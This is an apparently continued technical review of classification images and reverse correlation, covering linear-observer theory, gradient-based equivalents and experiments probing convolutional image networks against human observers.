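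3. Average the samples in each group, pixel by pixel.
4. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average, separately for blank and striped squares.
5. Add the two differences.

The averages must exclude the stripes because an observer with any skill says yes more often when the stripes are present. Averages of the full stimuli would therefore contain stripes even at pixels the observer ignores. The subtraction works because the noise on all trials with the same stimulus averages to about zero, so if the "yes" samples are brighter than average at some pixel, the "no" samples must be darker there.

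Many experiments present two noisy stimuli on each trial and ask which one contains the target. Neri computes one kernel from the noise on the target by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. For the noise on the other stimulus, the subtraction is reversed, because noise that makes a blank stimulus resemble the target leads to errors.

### Why the average noise resembles the template

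Ahumada proved that for a linear observer each of the four averages is the template multiplied by a single number, apart from sampling error. The proof assumes white Gaussian noise, where each pixel's noise is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 1. It also scales the template so that its squared weights add up to 1. This scaling doesn't restrict the result, because an observer who doubled every weight and the criterion would make the same choices.

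Suppose a square has two pixels and contains only noise. The observer has the template (0.8, 0.6) and no bias, so its decision variable is $z = 0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2$ and it answers yes whenever z is positive. If the noise is (1, −0.5), z is 0.5 and the observer answers yes. This noise is the sum of (0.4, 0.3), which is 0.5 times the template, and (0.6, −0.8), which contributes nothing to z.

Reversing the sign of the part that contributes nothing to z changes the sample to (−0.2, 1.1) but leaves z at 0.5, so the answer is still yes. The new sample is as likely as the old one, because the probability of a white Gaussian sample depends only on the sum of its squared values, which is 1.25 in both cases. The two samples average to (0.4, 0.3). Every possible sample has an equally likely partner that gets the same answer, so the average for each answer is a multiple of the template.

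The argument works for any number of pixels. It also works for striped squares, since the stripes shift z by a fixed amount, which is equivalent to moving the criterion. If the observer says yes when z exceeds b, the averages are

$$E[n \mid \text{yes}] = \frac{\varphi(b)}{1-\Phi(b)}\,w, \qquad E[n \mid \text{no}] = -\frac{\varphi(b)}{\Phi(b)}\,w$$

where w is the template, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. With b = 0, the two factors are 0.80 and −0.80. The averages in the example are (0.64, 0.48) and (−0.64, −0.48), and their difference is (1.28, 0.96). The weights have the same 4 to 3 ratio as in the template.

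### Why errors are more informative

The same formulas explain why Ahumada noticed, in his first classification images, that the averages from errors looked clearer than those from correct answers. If an observer without internal noise says yes to 24 percent of blank squares, the average false alarm contains 1.29 times the template, while the average correct "no" contains −0.41 times the template. Noise must resemble the template quite strongly to cause a false alarm, but the observer correctly answers "no" with almost any other noise.

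Adding the differences for blank and striped squares with equal weight is a good rule when the two error rates are equal. Otherwise, Ahumada recommends giving each difference a weight proportional to

$$N e^{-Z(p)^2/2}$$

where N is the number of trials with that stimulus, p is its error rate and Z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. With equal numbers of trials, 5 percent false alarms and 30 percent misses, the difference from the striped squares should count about 3.4 times as much as the one from the blank squares.

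An easy task therefore requires more trials to produce an equally precise image. With an error rate of 5 percent, the experimenter needs about 2.8 times as many trials as with an error rate of 50 percent. With an error rate of 24 percent, the experimenter needs only 1.2 times as many. Ahumada and Beard aimed for about 75 percent correct because they wanted plenty of errors but thought people could keep a stable template only if the task was fairly easy. A trained network's template does not drift, so the experimenter can use a very weak signal or noise alone.

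How the experimenter produces the errors also matters. Ahumada and Beard made their task harder by strengthening the noise and showing the stimulus for less time. Ahumada later considered the shorter display time a poor idea, because in the linear model it can increase errors only by worsening the template or increasing the internal noise.

### What internal noise does to the image

An observer with internal noise W says yes when z + W exceeds the criterion. The part of the external noise that the template does not pick up still has no effect on the answer and averages to zero. The image therefore keeps its shape but becomes fainter, because W now causes some of the answers.

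The sum z + W has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Without bias, its average on "yes" trials is therefore 0.80 times that. On average, z makes up a share of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the sum, so its own average is

$$E[z \mid \text{yes}] = \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

At σ = 1.35, the mean for people in Neri's survey, the image shrinks to 60 percent of its size. In the two-pixel example, the difference falls from (1.28, 0.96) to (0.76, 0.57), but the ratio of the two values is still 4 to 3.

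If the answers split evenly over N trials, each pixel in the difference has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{N}$, whatever σ is. A larger σ makes the image fainter, so the observer with σ = 1.35 needs $1+\sigma^2$, or about 2.8, times as many trials as an observer with σ = 0 to get an equally clear image, provided that their error rates are equal.

For an image with m pixels, noise alone and evenly split answers, the correlation between the estimated image and the true template is approximately

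$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi m(1+\sigma^2)}{2N}}}$$

The table gives this correlation for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size for handwritten digits in machine learning.

| Trials | σ = 0 | σ = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For a deterministic network, only the finite number of noise samples limits the precision of the classification image. Repeating a trial adds no information, because the same noise goes into the same group again, and counting every trial twice makes the reported standard errors too small by a factor of √2. A person's second answer to the same noise does carry some new information.

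### From templates to gradients

Most networks are not linear, so there may be no single template to recover. Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution, shows what the procedure estimates instead. Let f be a network's output, such as its logit difference, and let τ be the standard deviation of white Gaussian noise. For any reasonably smooth f,

$$E[n_i\, f(n)] = \tau^2\, E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\right]$$

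The left side is the average of the noise at pixel i times the output. The right side is τ² times the average slope of the output, which is how much f changes per unit of brightness when that pixel changes slightly. Dividing the left side by τ² therefore gives the network's gradient at pixel i, averaged over the noise. The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the normal density p satisfies $n\,p(n) = -\tau^2 p'(n)$.

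Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same quantity by starting with gradients. A map of the gradient for a single photograph usually looks speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the speckle comes from small-scale fluctuations in the gradient that mean little for the decision. Their method makes many copies of a photograph, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and averages the gradients of the noisy copies.

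A function of one pixel shows how this helps. Let the logit difference be $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value. The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope range from −4 to 6, so the gradient at a single $x$ could suggest a strong effect in either direction. The slope averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is 1.00 at every $x$, which matches the overall trend.

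Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connected SmoothGrad with LIME. LIME explains a single decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. They studied a version that adds Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear model. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and the linear fit both give

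$$C^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(n, f)$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the noise. For white noise, this is the average of noise times output divided by τ². A kernel from noise and logits, a SmoothGrad map and a linear fit thus estimate the same weights if all three use the same photograph, noise and output.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad can reach a given precision with a number of gradients that grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels. For the linear fit, the number of samples they proved sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of pixels. Both methods needed far fewer samples in practice, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. Gradients are therefore normally the better choice when an experimenter can compute them. Relating noise to outputs is useful when only the network's outputs are available, or when the study also includes human observers.

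### Choices or logits

Yes-or-no answers change only at the decision boundary, where the logit difference crosses zero. A classification image computed from these answers therefore averages over the parts of the boundary that the noise reaches, while one computed from logits averages the slope of the logit difference over all the noise.

The kernel computed from choices can differ from the one computed from logits. Suppose a network outputs yes whenever the first pixel is brighter than average, and the second pixel can increase a positive logit difference but never change its sign. The second pixel then has a positive weight in the kernel from logits but no weight in the kernel from choices. The kernel from choices better describes what determines the answer, while the kernel from logits also reflects what makes the network more confident.

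For a linear network the two kernels have the same shape, but the experimenter can also recover the size of the weights from the logits. Averaging the product of the noise and the logit difference requires about 64 percent as many samples as sorting by choice for the same precision. Regression requires far fewer. If the network has m pixels, m + 1 noise samples and their logit differences usually give enough equations to solve for the template and the constant exactly. In a nonlinear network, the linear fit leaves a remainder, and the experimenter needs more samples to average it out.

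Borji and Lin found that weighting each noise image by the network's confidence made little difference to their averages. They did not use regression there, so the result provides little evidence about how much an experimenter can gain from logits.

### When the kernel is blank

A classification image can be zero at every pixel even when the noise completely determines the answers. Consider an observer that multiplies the values of two pixels, measured relative to the average, and says yes when the product is positive. It says yes if both pixels are brighter than average or both are darker, and no if one is brighter and the other darker. The bright pairs and dark pairs cancel in the "yes" average, and the mixed pairs cancel in the "no" average, so the classification image is (0, 0).

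Using logits does not help, because the logit difference is $n_1n_2$ and its gradient, $(n_2, n_1)$, averages to zero. Brightening the first pixel shifts the logit difference toward yes when the second pixel is bright and toward no when it is dark. A double pass would still show perfect agreement.

To recover this rule, the experimenter has to examine pairs of pixels. A second-order kernel compares how pixels vary together on "yes" and "no" trials:

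$$H = \operatorname{cov}(n \mid \text{yes}) - \operatorname{cov}(n \mid \text{no})$$

In the example, the covariance between the two pixels is 0.64 on "yes" trials and −0.64 on "no" trials. Each pixel's own variance is 1 on both, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.27 \\ 1.27 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The positive entries off the diagonal mean that the observer favours yes when the pixels deviate from average in the same direction. The eigenvectors of the matrix break this down into two patterns. The pattern (1, 1) has a positive eigenvalue and (1, −1) a negative one. This matches the algebra, because

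$$n_1n_2 = \tfrac14(n_1+n_2)^2 - \tfrac14(n_1-n_2)^2$$

A large sum of either sign favours yes, and a large difference of either sign favours no.

With Gaussian noise, eigenvectors can also reveal how many patterns an observer uses. *What causes a neuron to spike?* gives the general result for neurons. If the response depends on the input only through K weighted sums, the covariance of the inputs that precede a spike differs from the overall covariance by a matrix of rank K, which has K nonzero eigenvalues. In real data, sampling error makes all the eigenvalues nonzero. Neri therefore pairs the noise at random with answers from other trials and keeps only the eigenvalues that lie outside the range that these random pairings produce.

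Second-order kernels need many more trials than first-order kernels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 first-order weights but 307,720 distinct second-order weights. Even both kernels together do not guarantee a complete description of the observer, because both would be blank for an observer that multiplied the values of three pixels.

Bias can also create false interactions. Suppose the linear observer with the template (0.8, 0.6) moves its criterion until it says yes to only 24 percent of noise samples. The covariance between the two pixels is then 0.15 lower on "yes" trials than on "no" trials, although the observer only takes their weighted sum. Joosten, Shamma and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Reweighting of Auditory Modulation Filters*, kept response bias low for this reason. With a network, the experimenter can avoid the problem by multiplying the two pixels' noise values together,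 multiplying the result by the centred logit difference (the logit difference minus its mean), and averaging over trials. For a linear network in white Gaussian noise, this average is zero whatever the bias.

An experimenter with access to gradients can check for nonlinearity with less computation by using VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) discusses it alongside SmoothGrad. In a linear network the variance is zero. For the observer that multiplies two pixels, the average gradient is zero but the variance is 1 at both pixels, which shows that the pixels affect the output even though the kernel is blank.

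### Comparing trials with and without the target

Another test for nonlinearity compares the classification images from trials with and without the target, and it requires no extra trials. A linear observer's response to a target in noise is the sum of its responses to the target and to the noise. The target adds the same amount every time, so the two images should have the same shape. Neri notes that departures from linearity usually make the image from the target trials stronger.

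Ahumada and Beard saw an extreme case when their observer looked for very fine stripes over 8,000 trials. The image from trials with stripes resembled the stripes, but no image appeared for trials without them. Uncertainty about position could explain this if the observer in effect applied several slightly shifted copies of the template and said yes when any of them matched. On blank trials, different copies would cause different false alarms, and their light and dark stripes would cancel in the average. On striped trials, the target would favour the copy in the correct position, so the noise there would have the most influence.

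Joosten and colleagues found a similar mismatch in hearing. Ten listeners tried to detect a brief change in level in the middle of a 300-millisecond burst of noise made up of nine segments, each with a randomly varied level. The kernels from bursts with and without the target differed markedly in shape and size, which a single template cannot explain. The researchers therefore used second-order kernels to estimate an early filter that comes before a nonlinear step in a model.

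That filter also changed with practice. Early in the experiment, listeners' choices partly followed the overall loudness of the noise. Later this relation was no longer significant, and listeners relied more on how the level changed within the burst. A kernel computed from all the trials would have blended the two strategies. A network with fixed weights cannot change its strategy with practice, so the experimenter can safely combine runs from different days.

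### Correlated noise

If neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, a pixel can appear in the average even though the observer ignores it. Suppose an unbiased observer uses only the first of two pixels, and the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.5. When the first pixel is bright enough to cause a yes, the second tends to be bright too, so the difference of averages is (1.60, 0.80).

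The general result for Gaussian noise is that the difference is proportional to Cw, the template multiplied by the noise covariance. Multiplying the image by the inverse of C undoes this, a correction known as whitening. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.60 \\ 0.80 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.60 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Borji and Lin point out that a whitened average is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the responses on the noise.

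Whitening can leave large sampling errors in the estimated weights. If the two pixels had a correlation of 0.95, the noise would rarely make one bright and the other dark, so the experiment would provide little information about the difference between their weights. The sampling error in that difference would be about 4.5 times as large as with white noise of the same strength. If a pattern never occurs in the noise, no correction can recover the observer's weight for it.

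Whitening can also fail if the noise is not Gaussian. Let the first pixel follow a standard normal distribution, and let the second always equal the square of the first minus 1. Their covariance is zero because the second pixel is equally bright whether the first is far above or equally far below its mean. Suppose an observer says yes when the first pixel exceeds 1 and ignores the second. The second pixel is still brighter than average on "yes" trials. Even after whitening, the kernel is about (1.81, 0.91), so the pixel that the observer ignores gets half as much weight as the one it uses, and more trials would not correct this error.

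Natural images cause the same difficulty. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* tested a simulated neuron with a known filter on correlated Gaussian noise and on natural scenes. Reverse correlation recovered the filter from the Gaussian noise but not from the natural scenes. The simulation used the exact average, so the failure was not due to too few samples. The method would have worked with any distribution if the response had been a linear function of the stimulus. *Maximally informative dimensions* presents an alternative for natural stimuli that replaces averaging with a search for the pattern that carries the most information about the response.

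### Choosing the noise

For a linear network, the strength of white noise doesn't affect the shape of the kernel. For a nonlinear network, it sets the size of the region over which the gradient is averaged, so changing the noise level can change the kernel's shape. Very weak noise gives a kernel close to the network's gradient at the original image, including its small-scale fluctuations. Stronger noise makes the average include more gradients at images farther from the original.

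No single noise level is correct in general. Smilkov and colleagues tried several and preferred a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range between an image's lowest and highest pixel values. The best level varied between images, and maps changed little beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knew what the correct map for a photograph would look like. Their figures are therefore reasonable starting points for making a legible map, though that map may not be faithful.

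Agarwal and colleagues proved that stronger noise also makes the kernels of similar images more alike. The largest possible difference between two kernels, relative to the distance between their images, is inversely proportional to the noise level. In their experiments, however, weaker noise required fewer samples for a stable estimate. Experimenters can repeat the analysis at several noise levels to check whether a conclusion depends on the level used.

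With noise alone, the stimuli may also look nothing like the network's training images. Borji and Lin's digit-recognition network labelled most of its white-noise images as 8. Training had not constrained its responses to such images, and its template for white noise may differ from the one it uses for digits.

The problem was much worse for networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin gave seven of them a million noise images, and each network left between 539 and 999 categories unused. Two networks put every image in a single category, so there was no average from another category to subtract. The size of the noise images may have been part of the cause, because they were 32 pixels wide and the networks were trained on images 224 pixels wide.

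Borji and Lin built this noise from small striped patches, combined to resemble real images, so it was not white. They hoped to waste fewer samples this way, and their classification images for handwritten digits did become clearer. In a further test, they generated noise with a briefly trained network. This noise already contained faint digits, and about 100 samples were enough.

Clearer classification images from digit-like noise are weak evidence of a better estimate. Correlations in the noise tend to make the average look somewhat like a digit, whatever the network's template is. Whitening can remove this effect if the noise is Gaussian, but noise from a trained generator usually isn't. A useful control is to run the same noise through a network with a different, known template and check whether the analysis recovers that template.

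Experimenters can keep the inputs closer to those the network normally receives by adding weak noise to real photographs. The network's answer may then never change, so they need to use its logits or gradients. Each kernel also describes the network's behaviour only near one photograph, and averaging over many photographs can hide what matters in each. As Smilkov and colleagues note, a network that recognises balls may respond to darker pixels in a dark ball on a bright background and to brighter pixels in a bright ball on a dark one. These weights could cancel when the two kernels are averaged.

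## Classification images of image networks

Most published classification images of networks come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and combine the results over several layers. These networks were the standard tool for recognising images when researchers began using the method on networks, and most of the studies date from 2018 to 2021.

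### Digits in white noise

Borji and Lin showed a million white-noise images to a small convolutional network they had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network recognised 99.2 percent of new digits. They then averaged the noise images it had classified as each digit, and the averages for 0 to 7 are easy to recognise. The network classified nine of the ten averages correctly but took the average for 8, its most frequent answer to noise, to be a 2.

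They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier that has one weight per pixel for each digit. It recognised 92.5 percent of new digits, but its averages look nothing like digits. Nor do the averages from two networks without convolutional layers, neither of which labelled any noise image as 1.

Borji and Lin then used the averages to classify real digits. They multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the digit whose average gave the highest total. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. For comparison, they did the same with templates that require access to the training data or the classifier's weights.

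| Templates | Real digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Classification images of the convolutional network | 25.8 percent |
| Classification images of logistic regression | 47.6 percent |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1 percent |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8 percent |

The images that look like digits did much worse than the ones that don't. A linear classifier gives a pixel a large weight if it helps to separate one digit from the others, whether or not the pixel is usually part of that digit. An accurate picture of the weights may therefore not look like a digit.

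The fidelity of a classification image, meaning how well it describes what the network does, depends on whether it can predict the network's own answers. Borji and Lin suggested that convolutional networks might extract features in the same way as human vision, because the networks' classification images make sense to people, but whether people can recognise an image doesn't measure its fidelity. Accuracy on real digits doesn't measure it either, since averages of the training images score 63 percent and don't come from a network.

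Borji and Lin blended classification images into the convolutional network's input. When the blend was 20 percent real digit and 80 percent classification image, the network chose the classification image's digit 21 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. With noise in place of the real digit, the figure was 67 percent. Noise offers less competing evidence than a digit, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest may arise because the classification image describes the network's behaviour in noise, which differs from its behaviour on digits. Average training images blended with real digits changed the network's answer 99 percent of the time, but they also altered the picture much more visibly.

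With ten possible answers, each average also depends on the competing digits. For a linear classifier and white Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, Stein's lemma gives the average of the noise labelled as digit k:

$$E[n \mid k] = \frac{1}{p_k}\sum_{j \ne k} c_{kj}\,(w_k - w_j)$$

Here $w_k$ is the template for digit k, and $p_k$ is the share of noise images that get the label k. $c_{kj}$ is never negative and is larger the more often k and j are nearly tied for the highest score. The average is therefore a mixture of differences between templates. If most noise images get the label 8, the averages for the other digits are likely to show mainly how their templates differ from the template for 8. The same reasoning applies to a nonlinear network, with gradients in place of templates.

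### Finding a planted rule

In their most convincing test, Borji and Lin planted a rule in the networks through the training data. They drew a cross, 3 pixels wide, in the top left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network classified ordinary digits almost perfectly but classified 0s that had the cross as 1s. Its classification images had a strong spot at the cross's location.

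The method also located a patch that made another network classify 8s as 9s, and one that made a third network classify birds as cats. Averaging the gradients over the training images also showed the planted patch, but more faintly. The two averages can differ because one is taken over noise and the other over training images.

All these patches were in a corner. A patch in the middle would be harder to notice among the strokes of a digit, and a rule that depended only on combinations of pixels might not appear in the classification image at all.

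Averaging can also recover parts of a network that the experimenter can inspect directly. Borji and Lin recorded how strongly single units in the first layer responded to noise, and the filters recovered by averaging matched the units' actual weights. Theory predicts this match because each of those units responds to a single weighted sum of pixels.

### From digits to photographs

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. Borji and Lin's classification images for it do not resemble the categories, but they classified 23.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. The average training images, which are also blurs, classified 28.7 percent correctly. Measured above the 10 percent expected by chance, the classification images' accuracy was 73 percent of the average training images' accuracy. The corresponding figure for the handwritten digits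 was only 30 percent, although those classification images are recognisable.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the classification images did little better than chance. Those of the best network, ResNet-152, correctly classified 0.18 percent of 50,000 photographs, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. Those of a slightly smaller version reached 0.15 percent. The sampling error is about 0.014 percentage points, so both results are above chance, but the other five networks' results are not clearly different from it. Borji and Lin described this as a pilot and expected more noise images to help.

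### Contours that are not there

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, used the method to compare a network with people on the Kanizsa square, an illusion made of four black discs whose missing wedges form the corners of a square. People see the edges of the square even in the blank gaps between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the sides seem to bulge outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"). Gold and colleagues had found in 2000 that when people judge whether the shape is fat or thin in noise, their classification images have weight in the gaps as well as at the discs.

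Baker and colleagues replaced the final layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs, with a single output for fat or thin. They trained only the connections to this output, using 22,000 images. Every training image had real contours drawn between the discs, so the network could improve its classifications by using the gaps.

A preliminary experiment used outline shapes without discs. The classification image showed the curved sides, which carried the only useful information, so the method worked on this network. To avoid the effects of the output's bias towards "fat", Baker and colleagues also correlated the noise at each pixel with the output's activity rather than with its classifications.

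For the main experiment, the contrast was lowered until the network was right about 75 percent of the time. The experiment had 100,000 trials with contours between the discs and 100,000 without. Both the contours and the discs influenced the output when the contours were present, but only the discs did when the contours were absent. The network was therefore judging the direction of the wedges, which is enough to solve the task.

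The map should have shown even a modest linear influence from the gaps, although Baker and colleagues judged it by eye. With 100,000 trials, each pixel's correlation has a standard error of about 0.003. If 1,000 pixels in the gaps had equal weights and together accounted for 10 percent of the variance in the output, each would have a correlation of 0.01, about three times the standard error. The map could have missed an effect that depends on combinations of pixels, such as whether a faint edge lines up with the discs on both sides. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the network is nonlinear and reported similar preliminary results from regression with a general linear model, but that kind of regression detects combinations only if the experimenter includes them as separate terms.

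Another weakness of the comparison with people is that Gold's participants saw each picture for at most half a second. With more time, they might have relied on the discs as well, though Baker and colleagues thought this unlikely because the illusion is so strong. Baker and colleagues also suggested that AlexNet might not fill in contours because it has no feedback connections and its training photographs rarely required it to complete a hidden object.

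### Judging the gender of a face

Training can make a network's classification image much more like people's. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) added noise to a face halfway between the average man and the average woman. Sixteen people each classified 1,000 of the noisy faces as male or female. VGG-Face, a convolutional network originally trained to identify individuals, classified 20,000 noisy faces after further training to classify gender. The correlation between the two classification images was 0.73.

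The noise consisted of wave patterns at five scales, so Song and colleagues could compare the images at each scale. The correlation was 0.87 at the coarsest scale and 0.11 at the finest. Some of this decline may be sampling error. The two finest scales contained 94 percent of the 4,092 wave components, and hardly any of these had a detectable effect on the answers.

AlexNet, which had learned to sort objects into categories, classified gender correctly for 89 percent of new faces after the same further training, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with people's. VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained on objects like AlexNet, also produced an image unlike people's. Song and colleagues concluded that a network needs experience in telling individual faces apart to use information as people do.

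They then applied each classification image as a template to 26,902 real faces. The template from VGG-Face separated women from men by 1.62 standard deviations, and the one from people by 1.58. If the scores are normally distributed, either template could classify about 79 percent of faces correctly. A scrambled template separated women from men by 0.30 standard deviations, and AlexNet's template separated them by 0.35 in the wrong direction.

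This last result weakens the conclusion about AlexNet. The network classified most real faces correctly, so a template that ranks them backwards cannot be a good description of how it classified them. AlexNet and people clearly responded differently to noise on one face, but they may have differed less on ordinary faces.

### How noise changes the network under study

Convolutional networks of that period were unusually sensitive to white noise. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested eight of these networks and 20 people on photographs from 16 categories. They blended each photograph with either white or correlated noise. The threshold was the photograph's share of the blend at which accuracy reached 50 percent, so a lower threshold means better resistance to noise.

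| Observer | Threshold in white noise | Threshold in correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People found objects easier to recognise in white noise than in the other kind of noise, but seven of the eight networks found them harder. This surprised Jang and colleagues, since averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of the white noise and leaves most of the object. When the photograph made up half of the blend or less, the networks answered "hare", "cat" and "couch" far too often.

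Such strong preferences leave few or no noise images for the other categories, as happened with ImageNet. In one of Borji and Lin's experiments on photographs of clothing, a network labelled 484,047 of a million structured noise images as bags and 3 as sandals, so the classification image for sandals was an average of three images.

Noise can also change which parts of an image a network relies on. Jang and colleagues asked people to mark the regions they had used to recognise each object. They then traced the output of VGG-19, another convolutional network, back through its layers to find the regions that mattered most to it, and compared the two sets. The regions matched well when the photograph made up at least 80 percent of the blend of photograph and noise. In heavier noise, people's regions reliably matched only those of a copy of VGG-19 trained on noisy photographs.

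A classification image made with strong noise may therefore show a difference between people and a network that would not exist for clean pictures. This could have affected Baker and colleagues' result, because they trained only the output of AlexNet, and not the layers below it, on images with noise of the same strength. Sensitivity to noise may also help explain the contrast between AlexNet and VGG-Face. In *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance*, a version of AlexNet trained on faces had a threshold of 0.25 for recognising faces, not far from people's 0.17. For objects, the thresholds were about 0.5 for networks and 0.26 for people. Training on faces may have made VGG-Face's answers more like people's partly by making it less sensitive to noise.

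The sensitivity is not inherent in convolutional networks. After training on clean photographs and both kinds of noise, VGG-19 outperformed all 20 people, and it did better in white noise than in correlated noise, as the people did. But an experimenter who trains a network on noise before computing its classification image is no longer studying the original network.

### Showing the stimulus through small windows

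An alternative to adding noise is to hide the stimulus and reveal parts of it through randomly placed, soft-edged windows called bubbles. A part matters to the network's answer if the network tends to be right when that part is visible and wrong when it is hidden.

In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018), Xu, Garrod and colleagues applied bubbles to a ten-layer network. They had trained it to identify 2,000 people from computer-generated images that varied in age, expression, pose and lighting, and it identified 99 percent of new images correctly. They separated each test face into five levels of detail, from fine to coarse, placed bubbles in each level, and recombined the visible parts. They ran 12,000 trials at each of ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 bubbles.

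For every pixel in every layer, mutual information was calculated between whether the pixel was visible and whether the network was right. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated. No features mattered in the finest layer. The eyebrows and nose mattered in the second finest, and the centre of the face mattered in the third. The two coarsest layers contributed information about the face as a whole.

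Xu and colleagues found a similar result in a separate test. Removing the finest level of detail lowered accuracy only from 100 to 97 percent, but removing the two finest lowered it to 16 percent. They also computed a class activation map, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to show where the evidence for an answer lies. The map highlighted much the same regions, but it had only 7 by 7 cells and could not separate fine from coarse detail.

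Bubbles leave the visible parts of a picture intact, which may be less disruptive than white noise, although a face seen through hundreds of small holes is not natural either. Unlike a classification image, the map has no sign, so it can show that the eyebrows matter but not whether darker eyebrows favour one identity or another.

Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) continued this work with generated faces and human observers in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*. They argued that a network that matches people's accuracy is equivalent to them only if it also uses equivalent features. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025) applies the same reasoning to rats, using bubbles among other methods to compare their visual strategies with those of VGG-16.

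Bubbles and noise can also be used with stimuli that people cannot see. *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2021) presented both as a general way to study any classifier. Its examples included a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a program that distinguishes speech from music, and another that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the body's electrical activity. For convolutional networks, the results matched those of established interpretation methods.

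Thoret and colleagues distinguish discriminative information, the parts of the input that most influence the decision, from represented information, the features most typical of each category. The two can be very different. For example, a stroke that 3s and 8s share is typical of both digits but doesn't help tell them apart.

### Getting by with fewer trials

Trials with small images are fast. Borji and Lin ran a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels through ResNet-152 in a little over two minutes. But the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For a linear network whose answers are evenly split, a correlation of 0.9 between the classification image and the true template takes about 5,200 trials at 28 by 28 pixels in black and white, and about a million at 224 by 224 pixels in colour. A million trials is far too many for people, and expensive if the experimenter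 has to pay to use the network.

The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to add the noise to a picture instead of showing noise alone. Participants in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* firmly believed they had seen the letter S in pure noise, but such experiments take thousands of trials per person. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, adding the noise to a blurred face reduces this to several hundred.

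An experimenter with a specific question can also restrict the noise to the region it concerns. *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields* recommends this for the fat/thin task, along with averaging the noise over key regions. It reports an effect in six people after 1,200 trials per condition, almost ten times fewer than in earlier studies. The same design would suit a network, where noise confined to the gaps between the discs would directly test whether anything there affects the output.

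Another approach is to build noise from fewer components. Borji and Lin adapted a design that Greene, Botros and colleagues (2014) used to study how people picture natural scenes. They described every training digit as a sum of 960 small striped patches and found 250 combinations of patches that accounted for 96 percent of the variation among the digits. Adding these combinations together in random amounts produced noise with faint, stroke-like structure. By the same formula as before, estimating 250 weights takes only about 1,700 trials, but the experimenter learns nothing about patterns that the 250 combinations cannot produce.

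With a million images of this noise, the digit templates classified 35.5 percent of real digits correctly, up from 25.8 percent with white noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 23.7 to 21.7 percent. Some of the gain for digits may have come from the noise's own resemblance to digits.

*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (2024) used a similar reduction from Thoret and colleagues' method. It needed between 9,800 and 20,000 noise samples per classifier to find which vocal features indicated lack of sleep.

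Noise can also vary the features that recognition software extracts from an image, such as edges and shapes, instead of its pixels. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick and colleagues) used an algorithm to turn 150,000 random sets of feature values into images, which online workers judged. Pixel noise extremely rarely contains anything resembling an object, but random features produce blobs and edges that people can interpret. Workers received 10 cents per 100 images, so 150,000 answers cost about $150.

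The templates worked on real photographs. Vondrick and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a template ranks pictures of the object above other pictures. With features from a convolutional network, the score was 23.8 percent for televisions, compared with 2.6 percent by chance, but only 6.0 percent for bottles, compared with 4.5 percent by chance. The same noise produced different templates in different groups of people. The sports ball template from workers in India was red, like a cricket ball, and the one from workers in the United States was orange or brown, like a basketball or an American football. The noise contained some information about real objects, because the network's features came from training on photographs.

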